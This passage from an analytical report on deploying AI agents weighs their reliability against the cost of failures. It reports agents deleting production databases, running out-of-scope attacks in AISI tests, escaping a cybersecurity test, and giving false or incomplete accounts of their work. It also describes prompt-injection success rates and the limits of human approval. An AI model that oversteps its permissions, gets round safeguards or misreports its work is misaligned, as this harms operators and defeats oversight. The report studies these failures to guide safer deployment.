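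Here too, attempts are often not independent. An agent that ignores a malicious email once will probably ignore a hundred copies of it. A serious attacker would write different versions instead, and could test them on their own copy of the agent until one worked. That version might then work against every company that uses the same agent.

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (February 2026) reports tests in which an attacker could try repeatedly to mislead the model. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the attacker succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases. Anthropic's safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a coding environment, the attacker did not succeed even after 200 attempts.

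If attempts were independent and each had a 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have had an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and almost 100% in 200. The agent must therefore have been easy to mislead in some situations and very hard to mislead in others. For an operator, the most important finding is that the same model withstood every attack in one environment and failed in most cases in the other, so a low attack success rate for a coding agent is no reason to trust the model with a web browser. Newer models may also have quite different rates.

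Even if all 200 attempts in a test fail, that result alone rules out only success rates above about 1.5%. At 1.5%, an attacker with 100 new attempts would still have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The test also covers only the attacks that the testers thought of.

An agent's success rate on ordinary tasks is almost no guide to whether it will follow an attacker's instructions. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 emails a month, of which ten are hostile. If it handles every ordinary email correctly but follows the instructions in all ten hostile ones, its success rate is 99.9%. An attacker can also choose the kind of email the agent handles worst and send more of it. The agent may complete the user's task while also following the hostile instructions, and a test that checks only the user's task would count that as a success.

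Suppose that each hostile email has a 20% chance of misleading the agent and that each successful attack costs the company $50,000. The ten emails cause two incidents a month on average, or $100,000 of damage, which is $10 for every email the agent handles. That is probably more than the agent saves. If a better model lowers the rate to 1%, the average cost falls to 50 cents per email.

The attacker can undo this improvement by sending more hostile emails. With 1,000 a month instead of ten, the better model would cause ten incidents, and the cost would rise to about $45 for each email it handles. The company can't control how many hostile emails arrive, but it can limit the damage from each successful attack. If the agent can only draft replies, and a person has to approve anything that sends money or private data, an attacker who misleads the agent still needs that person's approval.

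## Agents that can delete data or act outside their instructions

An agent can do serious harm even when nobody is trying to mislead it. For example, it could delete a company's records while fixing a minor fault. Success rates usually don't measure such damage.

Suppose an agent completes 95 of 100 tasks, and the operator gains $100 from each success and loses $100 from each failure. The operator's net gain is $9,000. If the agent also deletes a database during one of the 95 successful tasks, at a cost of $50,000, the operator loses $41,000 overall, even though the success rate is still 95%.

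### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent, which builds and runs software from written requests, deleted a user's production database during a code freeze, when it was not supposed to change anything. The user, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for business-software companies, had declared the freeze while building an application with the agent. The database held the application's live data, including records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

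The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback to an earlier version would not work, according to Fortune (2025). In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent had claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. But the rollback worked, and he recovered the data. A user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion should never be possible. The company began automatically separating development and production databases, and improved its rollback system. It also added a planning-only mode that lets users discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. The separation is probably the most important change, because an agent that ignores an instruction such as a code freeze still can't delete a database it has no means of reaching.

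### The PocketOS deletion

In 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent was supposed to fix a mismatch in the login details in the company's staging environment, a separate system used for testing. The Zambian Observer's *AI Coding Agent Wipes Startup’s Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent searched the code and found an access token in an unrelated file. The token gave broad access to PocketOS's account with Railway, its hosting company.

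The agent used that token to delete a storage volume that held the live data, with a single command that took nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same storage, so the command deleted those too.

Accounts of the recovery differ. The Zambian Observer reports that restoring the data from an older backup took more than 30 hours, and that staff rebuilt recent records by hand from calendars and payment emails. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reports that three months of reservations and new customer sign-ups were gone, but that the company recovered its data two days later. Even if PocketOS got everything back, its customers had to run their businesses without the data in the meantime.

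When PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed instead of checking. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The access token and the location of the backups are better established, and a company can change both.

Replit's remedy alone would not have protected PocketOS, which already had a separate testing environment. The token let the agent reach the live system from there. A separate testing environment protects live data only if none of the login details the agent has or can find work on the live system.

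Newer models have made similar mistakes. *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Antipov, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one in July and destroyed it. This agent reported its mistake, but backups restored only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a production that lost months of work on a finished season after an agent got access to the production server.

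Cases like these can't show how often agents delete data, because companies rarely report when an agent works without incident, and nobody knows how many tasks agents with this much access complete.

### Measured rates of out-of-scope actions

AISI has published some of the few available rates. In its tests from July 2026, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions could be from about 4% to 15%.

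Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI counted 19 separate actions by Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, some of them against real people and organisations. AISI knew of no resulting harm. The agents were doing a cybersecurity test, so their task already involved attacking something.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests and actions. Willison argues that real attacks were unsurprising under these conditions. The conditions explain how the agents could reach real organisations, but not why they went beyond their task without being asked. The 8% figure is also not a good estimate for agents doing ordinary work such as processing invoices.

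In September, AISI reported on simulations that put no live systems at risk. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never did so, though Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that AISI used a smaller set of tests for that model.

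AISI had again switched off the cyber classifiers and did not use OpenAI's standard safeguards, which should block such attacks. The 29.2% therefore measures how often the model carries out an attack without these protections. AISI also warned that the models may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. In some runs, Astra identified an action as out of scope in its reasoning but took it anyway, for instance because the action seemed harmless or because nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

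Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. A person might have refused and prevented some of the attacks, so Astra's 29.2% could overstate the risk for an operator who answers such requests. This caveat does not apply to unattended use.

OpenAI's test ranked the same two models in the opposite order. OpenAI built it after July's Hugging Face incident, in which its agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into another company's systems. The test measures whether a model that faces a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%.

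Both results can be correct because they come from different situations. OpenAI may have fixed the failure it already knew about but not others. An operator therefore can't use the rate from either test as x, the share of attempts with an out-of-scope action, in the first section's formula.

The rates do limit how much harm each out-of-scope action can cause before the agent loses money. If a successful task is worth 100 (V = 100), even an agent that succeeds every time and costs nothing to run loses money when its out-of-scope actions cost more than 100/x each on average, where x is the rate of such actions. That limit is about 1,200 at a rate of 8% and about 340 at 29.2%, which is slightly more than the value of three successful tasks.

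### The withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, partly because the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back for instructions. In some tests, the model also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

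Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did not quite meet the company's standard for staying within scope or for telling users about its work. OpenAI did not publish rates with this explanation, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, the date of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as reporting that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those that resemble agent work. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, these tests check whether a model takes destructive actions, exceeds its permissions or carries out attacks outside the authorised task.

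OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, not with the withheld model. The comparison is evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is no worse than GPT-6 Astra, but AISI had found GPT-6 Astra attacking simulated software outside its scope.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI is investigating why, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Such omissions can turn a harmless failure into a harmful one. For example, if an agent can't copy a customer database but reports only that the migration is finished, staff may delete the original and lose the data.

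The new model also showed more signs of recognising tests. In a recent OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is the opposite of what one might expect if recognising a test made models behave better in it. Models that scored better in tests also tended to do better in real use, so tests may still rank models correctly when the measured rates are wrong.

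### Safety levels in aviation and industry

Engineers have long set numerical limits for failures that can kill people. Under American and European guidance for large passenger aircraft, a failure is catastrophic if it would prevent a safe flight and landing, and each such failure should occur no more than about once per billion flight hours on average. The limit is about once per 10 million hours for hazardous failures and once per 100,000 hours for major ones.

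The figure of one in a billion comes from accident records. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new aircraft to have no more than one such accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that limit equally among them, which gave one in a billion per flight hour for each.

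Aviation rules also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe. PocketOS would have failed this requirement, since one command destroyed both the data and its backups.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a limit on dangerous failures. For a system that has to work at most once a year, such as a shut-off valve, the limit is the probability of a dangerous failure each time it is needed. For a system that works more often, or continuously, the limit is the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

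| Level | Dangerous failures, rarely needed system | Dangerous failures, frequently or continuously used system | Uses without failure needed to test a rarely needed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 uses | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million hours | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 uses | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million hours | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 uses | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million hours | 3,000 |
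| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 uses | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion hours | 30,000 |

The last column, which is not part of the standard, applies the rule of three at 95% confidence to the less strict end of each range.

SIL 2 allows one failure in 200 uses only for protection that acts after something else has gone wrong and is therefore rarely needed. That limit does not apply to an agent that fails one in 200 of its routine tasks. If a tank overheats once in ten years and its shut-off valve fails one time in 200, the tank goes unprotected about once in 2,000 years. An agent that does 200 tasks a day at the same failure rate fails about once a day.

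#### Rates per hour and per task

To convert a failure rate per task into a rate per hour, an operator multiplies it by the number of tasks the agent does per hour. If an agent deletes a live database once per million tasks and does one task a day, it deletes one about every 24 million hours. At 60 tasks an hour, it deletes one about every 17,000 hours, which is 1,440 times as often, even though its reliability per task is the same.

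The hours also have to measure the agent's running time, not the human working time used for time horizons. A company running 1,000 copies of an agent at once accumulates 1,000 agent-hours every hour.

Even the correct conversion assumes that risk is spread fairly evenly over the tasks. An agent might do thousands of tasks without encountering a command that could delete anything, and then encounter several in one afternoon. A rate averaged over tasks without such commands would understate the risk for a company that then gave the agent only database work.

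#### How much testing these levels need

Showing that an agent fails less than once per billion hours takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is roughly 340,000 years for a single agent running around the clock, or about 340 years for 1,000 copies. The developer would replace the model long before the test finished.

Aircraft makers don't test this way either. They calculate the risk from the measured failure rates of individual parts and how many parts would have to fail together. They don't assign a failure probability to software. Instead, the aviation software standard requires stricter development and checking where a fault would do more harm, and IEC 61508 takes a similar approach.

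Neither method is easy to apply to an agent. A language model has no separate parts with known failure rates, and its developer can't trace each action to code that somebody wrote and checked.

Most companies do not need aviation's level of reliability, because losing a booking database does not kill anyone. Suppose an agent earns an average of 50 per task after subtracting losses from ordinary failures, and deleting the database would cost 500,000. The operator breaks even if the agent deletes the database once in 10,000 tasks. Showing that deletions are rarer than that takes about 30,000 tasks without a deletion.

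A tester can reduce that number by deliberately creating dangerous situations. If an agent meets a command that could delete live data in one task out of 100, it can mishandle one such situation in 100 and still stay within the limit. About 300 tests of that situation would be enough, but only if they resemble the real one. The tests also cover only the dangers the tester thought of. AISI built its September simulations partly on earlier incidents and warned that finding failures no previous model has shown is still an open problem.

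### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risk, its autonomy and the setting. The Act's articles on oversight and accuracy do not set a required success rate.

The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour and stay aware that they may trust its output too readily. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output and stop the system safely.

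Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve every action. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though some policing and border control uses are exempt.

Under Article 15, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout its life. Providers must state its accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which providers can achieve through measures such as backups and fail-safe plans.

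The law covers very different systems, so it makes sense that it sets no number. But this leaves each provider to decide what "appropriate" means and to defend that decision. Technical standards may eventually give more precise requirements for particular uses.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants and assessing people's credit. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts and toys.

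An agent like the one at PocketOS would normally fall outside both groups. Being able to delete a company's database does not by itself make a coding agent high-risk under the Act, so most businesses will have to set their own limits.

### How reversible actions lower the required success rate

In the first section's formula, the break-even success rate for unattended use is (L + c + xE)/(V + L), where E is the cost of an out-of-scope action. Limited permissions reduce x, because the agent has fewer ways to do harm. Backups reduce E. If a backup works with probability u and restoring it costs R, the average cost of a deletion falls from E to:

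(1 − u)E + uR

In this example, V = 100, L = 100 and the agent costs nothing to run. It deletes a live database once in 1,000 tasks, and each deletion costs 500,000 without a backup. If a backup works 95% of the time and costs 2,000 to restore, the average cost of a deletion falls to 26,900. The table is also based on the assumption that limited permissions prevent nine out of ten deletions.

| Protection | Deletions | Average cost of a deletion | Expected loss per task | Break-even success rate |
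|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 tasks | 500,000 | 500 | none is high enough |
| Limited permissions | 1 in 10,000 tasks | 500,000 | 50 | 75% |
| Backup | 1 in 1,000 tasks | 26,900 | 27 | 63% |
| Both | 1 in 10,000 tasks | 26,900 | 3 | 51% |

Without protection, even an agent that completes every task loses money. Using both kinds of protection brings the required success rate close to the 50% that an agent that never deletes anything would need, and the company can do this without a better model.

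Being able to undo mistakes also lowers L, the loss from an ordinary failure. If L = 900 and staff notice nine in ten failures soon enough to undo them at a cost of 10 each, the average loss falls to 99 and the required success rate falls from 90% to about 50%. Unlike review, this check happens after the action takes effect, so it works only where a short-lived mistake does little damage.

#### Backups that work when an agent fails

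A backup protects data only if the mistake that destroys the data can't also destroy the backup. The agent therefore should not have login details that can delete the backups, and the company should keep the backups on separate storage. The company also has to practise restoring them, because otherwise the 95% in the example is a guess.

The amount of data lost also depends on the age of the backup. A company that copies its database every 24 hours loses 12 hours of records on average if an agent deletes the live version at a random time. If the newest usable copy is three months old, the company may have to use emails to rebuild the bookings made since then.

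Companies also need to keep backups for longer than it takes to notice the damage. If an agent deletes a whole database, the failure is obvious within minutes, but if it changes a few hundred records, the errors may go unnoticed for weeks. If the company keeps copies for only seven days, every copy could contain the errors by then. Late discovery is more likely when agents leave problems out of their reports.

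Companies can make some deletions reversible by delaying them. A deletion command could hide the data immediately but erase it only after a week, which requires little more than extra storage. With such a delay, PocketOS could have restored its volume without rebuilding anything, as long as the agent could not also use its token to cancel the delay.

#### Permissions and their limits

Limiting an agent's permissions protects against more than backups do, because restoring a database does not reverse a payment, unsend an email or undo the leak of a customer list. Requiring a person's approval can stop these actions before they happen, and it also limits the damage from hostile emails. The agent can run the same commands on copied data in a test system, where a wrong command does no lasting harm.

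Restrictions can lower an agent's success rate, since some tasks need access to live data. In the table's example, a fall from 90% to 80% would cost the operator 20 per task, but limited permissions would still be worth it because they reduce the expected loss from deletions by 450 per task.

A separate barrier also makes safety easier to test. Suppose 3,000 tasks show that an agent attempts a forbidden deletion less than once in 1,000 tasks, and 30,000 blocked attempts show that the permission system lets through fewer than one in 10,000. If the two kinds of failure are independent, a forbidden deletion happens less than once in 10 million tasks. Testing the agent and the permission system together would take about 30 million tasks to show the same thing.

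Independence is a strong assumption, because an agent that can't get past a barrier may look for a way around it, as the PocketOS agent did when it found the token. AISI warned that isolation and monitoring may become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee. A test of a permission system should therefore check that it rejects forbidden commands and also let capable agents search for ways around it.

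OpenAI now uses both restrictions and monitoring on its own agents. Infobae reports that the company built Control Room, a central system that monitors models' tasks and can stop them. After the year's security incidents, OpenAI also paused training of its most capable systems and cut off their internet access before resuming, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Monitoring can limit the harm from an action that takes hours, but at PocketOS a person would have had nine seconds to notice the deletion and stop it.

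## How people supervise agents at work

An agent can work with a lower success rate if a person checks its work, but only if that person notices its mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands that a coding agent seemed to propose. People who run several agents at once also have less time for each check.

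### Approval, review and monitoring

Approval requires a person to permit each action before the agent takes it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. A user can prevent an irreversible deletion this way, but sees only one command at a time, and a hundred commands that are each harmless can still produce a wrong result.

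Reviewing the finished result means judging the work as a whole, as a maintainer does with a pull request. The reviewer can reject bad code, but it is too late to prevent any damage the agent did while working.

Monitoring is a kind of unattended use in which a person watches the agent and can interrupt it. That person has time to stop an agent that spends an hour on the wrong approach, but not one that deletes a database in nine seconds, as one did at PocketOS.

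### How much people leave to agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and Anthropic's API, the interface through which other companies use its models. Anthropic could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but it could only examine API actions individually.

New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, as The Decoder reports. Among users with around 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people who had just started. (A turn is the work the agent does before it stops and waits for the user.)

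These figures suggest that people move from approving agents' actions to monitoring them as they gain experience. The figures don't show how well people monitor, because Anthropic counted interruptions and not the mistakes users missed. People who dislike delegating may also have stopped using Claude Code long before their 750th session, which would raise the share among those who stayed.

Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September. Anthropic sees a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, and cites METR's estimate of nearly five hours for the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5. The comparison is weak because METR's estimate is based on how long tasks take people, while the 45 minutes is the agent's running time. Users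 who keep the agent on shorter tasks may do so because they need a success rate above 50%.

By the summer, many users had largely stopped approving actions. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off, and that 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. On 14 August, Anthropic replaced user approval with an automatic check as the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

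*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found much tighter control in other kinds of work. The researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025, and based their main results on the 86 survey responses about agents in regular use or a pilot phase. Finance, technology and corporate services were the most common fields. Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said fewer than ten and 47% said fewer than five.

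Short runs limit how far errors can build up. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes ten steps without an error 90% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed also fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. Some let the agent only read data or suggest actions for an engineer to carry out.

In the same survey, 74% of the 31 people who answered a question about evaluation said they relied on human checking. The survey doesn't cover how many errors the checkers found. The respondents came mostly from the researchers' professional networks. Models have also improved a great deal since 2025, so today's agents may well run for longer than those in the survey.

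### What people catch

In Anthropic's experiment, testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 of the 1,053 testers refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

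In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic describes approval fatigue, where people who have to click "approve" repeatedly stop paying attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's automatic classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block each proposed action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (5%), compared with 15% of the ones it blocked. Using both would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%, so an operator can't assume that a person will catch what an automatic check misses.

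People may do better in real work than the testers, who had nothing of their own to lose. Someone working on a live database, for example, might read more carefully. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and did not report in its announcement how many safe commands the classifier blocked in the experiment.

Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, but less clearly. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most commands are safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic also had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

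#### The effect on the required success rate

The first section's formula for reviewed work used a catch rate of 90% for failures. The table replaces that figure with the testers' results. In its calculations, a success is worth 100, an undetected failure loses 900, each check costs 10 and the agent costs nothing to run.

| Who checks | Failures caught | Success rate the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
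| Nobody | 0% | 90.0% |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 90.6% |
| All testers | 13.6% | 89.7% |
| Reviewer assumed in the first section | 90% | 52.6% |

A tired tester's checks slightly raise the required success rate because they cost more than they save. Approving a command takes less time than reviewing a finished task, so a cost of 10 may be an overestimate. But even if the checks were free, a detection rate of 13.6% would lower the required success rate only to 88.6%.

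The 13.6% applies to quick decisions about single commands, and people may catch far more when they read a finished result. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Users apparently look harder at a decision that covers a whole piece of work, although they may also reject a plan that has no errors because they prefer another approach.

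The available studies of finished-code review compare reviewers under different conditions but do not report what share of errors they catch. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled experiment in which expert developers were given AI-written reviews. The experts found more minor problems than without this help, but no more of the serious ones, and they saved no time. The AI's comments had drawn their attention to different parts of the code. By the formula, such help reduces L little, because most of L comes from serious errors.

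Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. According to research summarised in *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), developers trust AI-written code too much, skip critical review and rate it as more secure than human-written code, despite evidence to the contrary. The paper also cites a study in which 45% of AI-written code samples failed security tests. A reviewer who expects almost no flaws will probably stop looking too early.

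An operator can measure d, the share of failures caught, by planting known errors in a sample of results and counting how many the reviewers find. If reviewers find 90 of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between about 82% and 95%, provided the planted errors resemble the agent's own.

### More code than people can review

Reviewers also need time to review the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged per month. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

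The company roughly reached its target in April 2026, when it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many as before. The table shows how review changed. Its last two columns convert the shares into numbers, starting from 100 pull requests.

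| Kind of review | Share before | Share after | Number before | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and commented | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

The number of the company's pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, though people also commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

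Code quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to fix a bug soon after merging an AI-authored change than to add a feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that these measures miss many defects. Developers also reverse a faulty change only if somebody notices the error. If the code was as good as before, either the AI reviewers successfully replaced the human ones or many of the human reviews had never caught much.

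The company gave its developers unlimited use of AI tools and had many new projects, so its gain in output is probably larger than most companies could expect. The shift in review seems to be more widespread. The 2026 paper *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* measures how often pull requests in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations were formally reviewed by a person other than the author. The rate stayed at about 80% for changes without traces of AI and was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with such traces. It fell below 30% for people who run fleets of agents.

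Agents are only part of the explanation. The fleet operators' rate was already about 50% in early 2024, before these tools existed, and the gap between AI changes and other changes disappears when the researchers weight the data by contributor. *On Autopilot?* (2026) also finds that most open-source changes people made with AI were closed without an explicit review.

People can take longer to review AI-written code than human-written code. An analysis of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review. He et al. found no extra rounds at their company, but AI-authored changes took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a merge.

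#### From code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing website GitHub. They compared developers who had adopted an AI tool with similar ones who had not. Autocomplete tools raised the number of code changes by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. The same developers started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan.

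A developer who makes 2.8 times as many code changes but 1.3 times as many releases puts more than twice as many changes into each release. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap between changes and releases to human bottlenecks, which include review but also testing and deciding what to build. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means more of one makes up for very little of the other.

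The economists' standard formula shows how strong this limit is. If A is the agents' work, H is people's work and both start at 1 with equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Raising A to 2.8 while H stays at 1 increases output by 24%, and raising A without limit increases it by only 26%. These figures assume equal weights, but with any weights, output stops growing unless people do more of their part or find ways to need less of it. Across four app marketplaces, the researchers found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

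### One person with 4 or 16 agents

By mid-October 2026, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once and more than 10% ran at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. These numbers probably overstate how many results each person has to check, because in its September report OpenAI counted the daily peak of agents running at once and included agents that other agents had started.

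Total review time is the number of agents, times the hours each runs, times the review time needed per hour of agent work. In OpenAI's GDPval study, review took about 16 minutes for each hour of professional work. The first row of the table uses that ratio and assumes agents work at human speed for eight hours. The last column uses OpenAI's own average for October, when agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day.

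| Review per hour of agent work | 4 agents | 16 agents | OpenAI's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 8.6 hours a day | 34.5 hours a day | 12.3 hours a day |
| 5 minutes | 2.7 hours | 10.7 hours | 3.8 hours |
| 1 minute | 0.5 hours | 2.1 hours | 0.8 hours |

At the GDPval ratio, reviewing the work of four agents takes more than a full working day, and 16 agents would need more than four full-time reviewers. Agents often work faster than people, which increases the review time needed. If an agent does three hours of human work in one hour, the times in the first row triple.

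A researcher who sets aside four hours a day for review can give each of four agents 7.5 minutes for every hour the agent works, or each of 16 agents less than two minutes. That may be enough to check that a training run is still going, but not to read several hundred lines of new code. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks described in the OpenAI section needed an intervention, which takes up more of the researcher's day.

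Approving requests becomes impractical even sooner. If each agent asks for permission ten times an hour, a person with four agents gets a request every 90 seconds, and a person with 16 gets one about every 23 seconds. The person with 16 agents would reach 50 requests in 19 minutes, and after 50 requests Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands.

It is also hard to tell whether running so many agents saves time. In February, METR (2026) said its measurements of time spent per task were unreliable for developers who use several agents at once.

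### Why better agents can be harder to supervise

A check prevents an expected loss of (1 − p)dL, by the formula in the first section, so it becomes less valuable as the success rate p rises. The table again uses L = 900, and its third column assumes that a person reviews 20 results a day.

| Success rate | Failures in 1,000 results | Working days per failure | Value of a check that catches 90% | Value of a check that catches 13.6% |
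|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | ¼ | 162 | 24.5 |
| 95% | 50 | 1 | 40.5 | 6.1 |
| 99% | 10 | 5 | 8.1 | 1.2 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 50 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

If a check costs 10, a good reviewer is well worth the cost when the agent succeeds 95% of the time, but not when it succeeds 99% of the time. An operator who cares only about average profit is right to stop checking at 99%. Stopping is a problem if L is larger than the operator thinks, or if the agent gets worse after the checks stop.

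Rare failures also make it harder to stay careful. At a 95% success rate, the reviewer has about one failure a day to find. At 99.9%, ten weeks of reviewing produce one failure on average, and a reviewer who reads everything closely has almost the same record as one who approves everything unread. Neither the reviewer nor a manager can easily tell from that record whether the checking works. In Anthropic's experiment, people became less careful over a session, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment could not measure the effect of making such commands rarer.

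As in the search for security flaws, false alarms matter more when real failures are rare. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of failures and wrongly rejects 1% of good results. If the agent succeeds 95% of the time, about 83% of the rejected results are actual failures. If it succeeds 99% of the time, that share falls to 48%. About half of the reviewer's objections are then mistaken, and the reviewer may start accepting results they doubt.

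As agents improve, the failures that remain may be the hardest ones to spot. Suppose an agent fails five tasks in 100. Four of the failures are obvious, and a reviewer always catches them. The fifth is subtle, and the reviewer catches it half the time, so the overall detection rate is 90%. If a new model eliminates the four obvious failures, the success rate rises from 95% to 99%, but the detection rate falls to 50% and the value of a check falls from 8.1 to 4.5. The new model saves the work of redoing four tasks in every 100, but one task in 200 still fails undetected, the same as before.

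### Cheaper oversight

These calculations assume that a person checks everything in the same way. Operators can reduce the work by reviewing a sample of the results, having a program do part of the checking, or having people check only the actions that could do serious damage.

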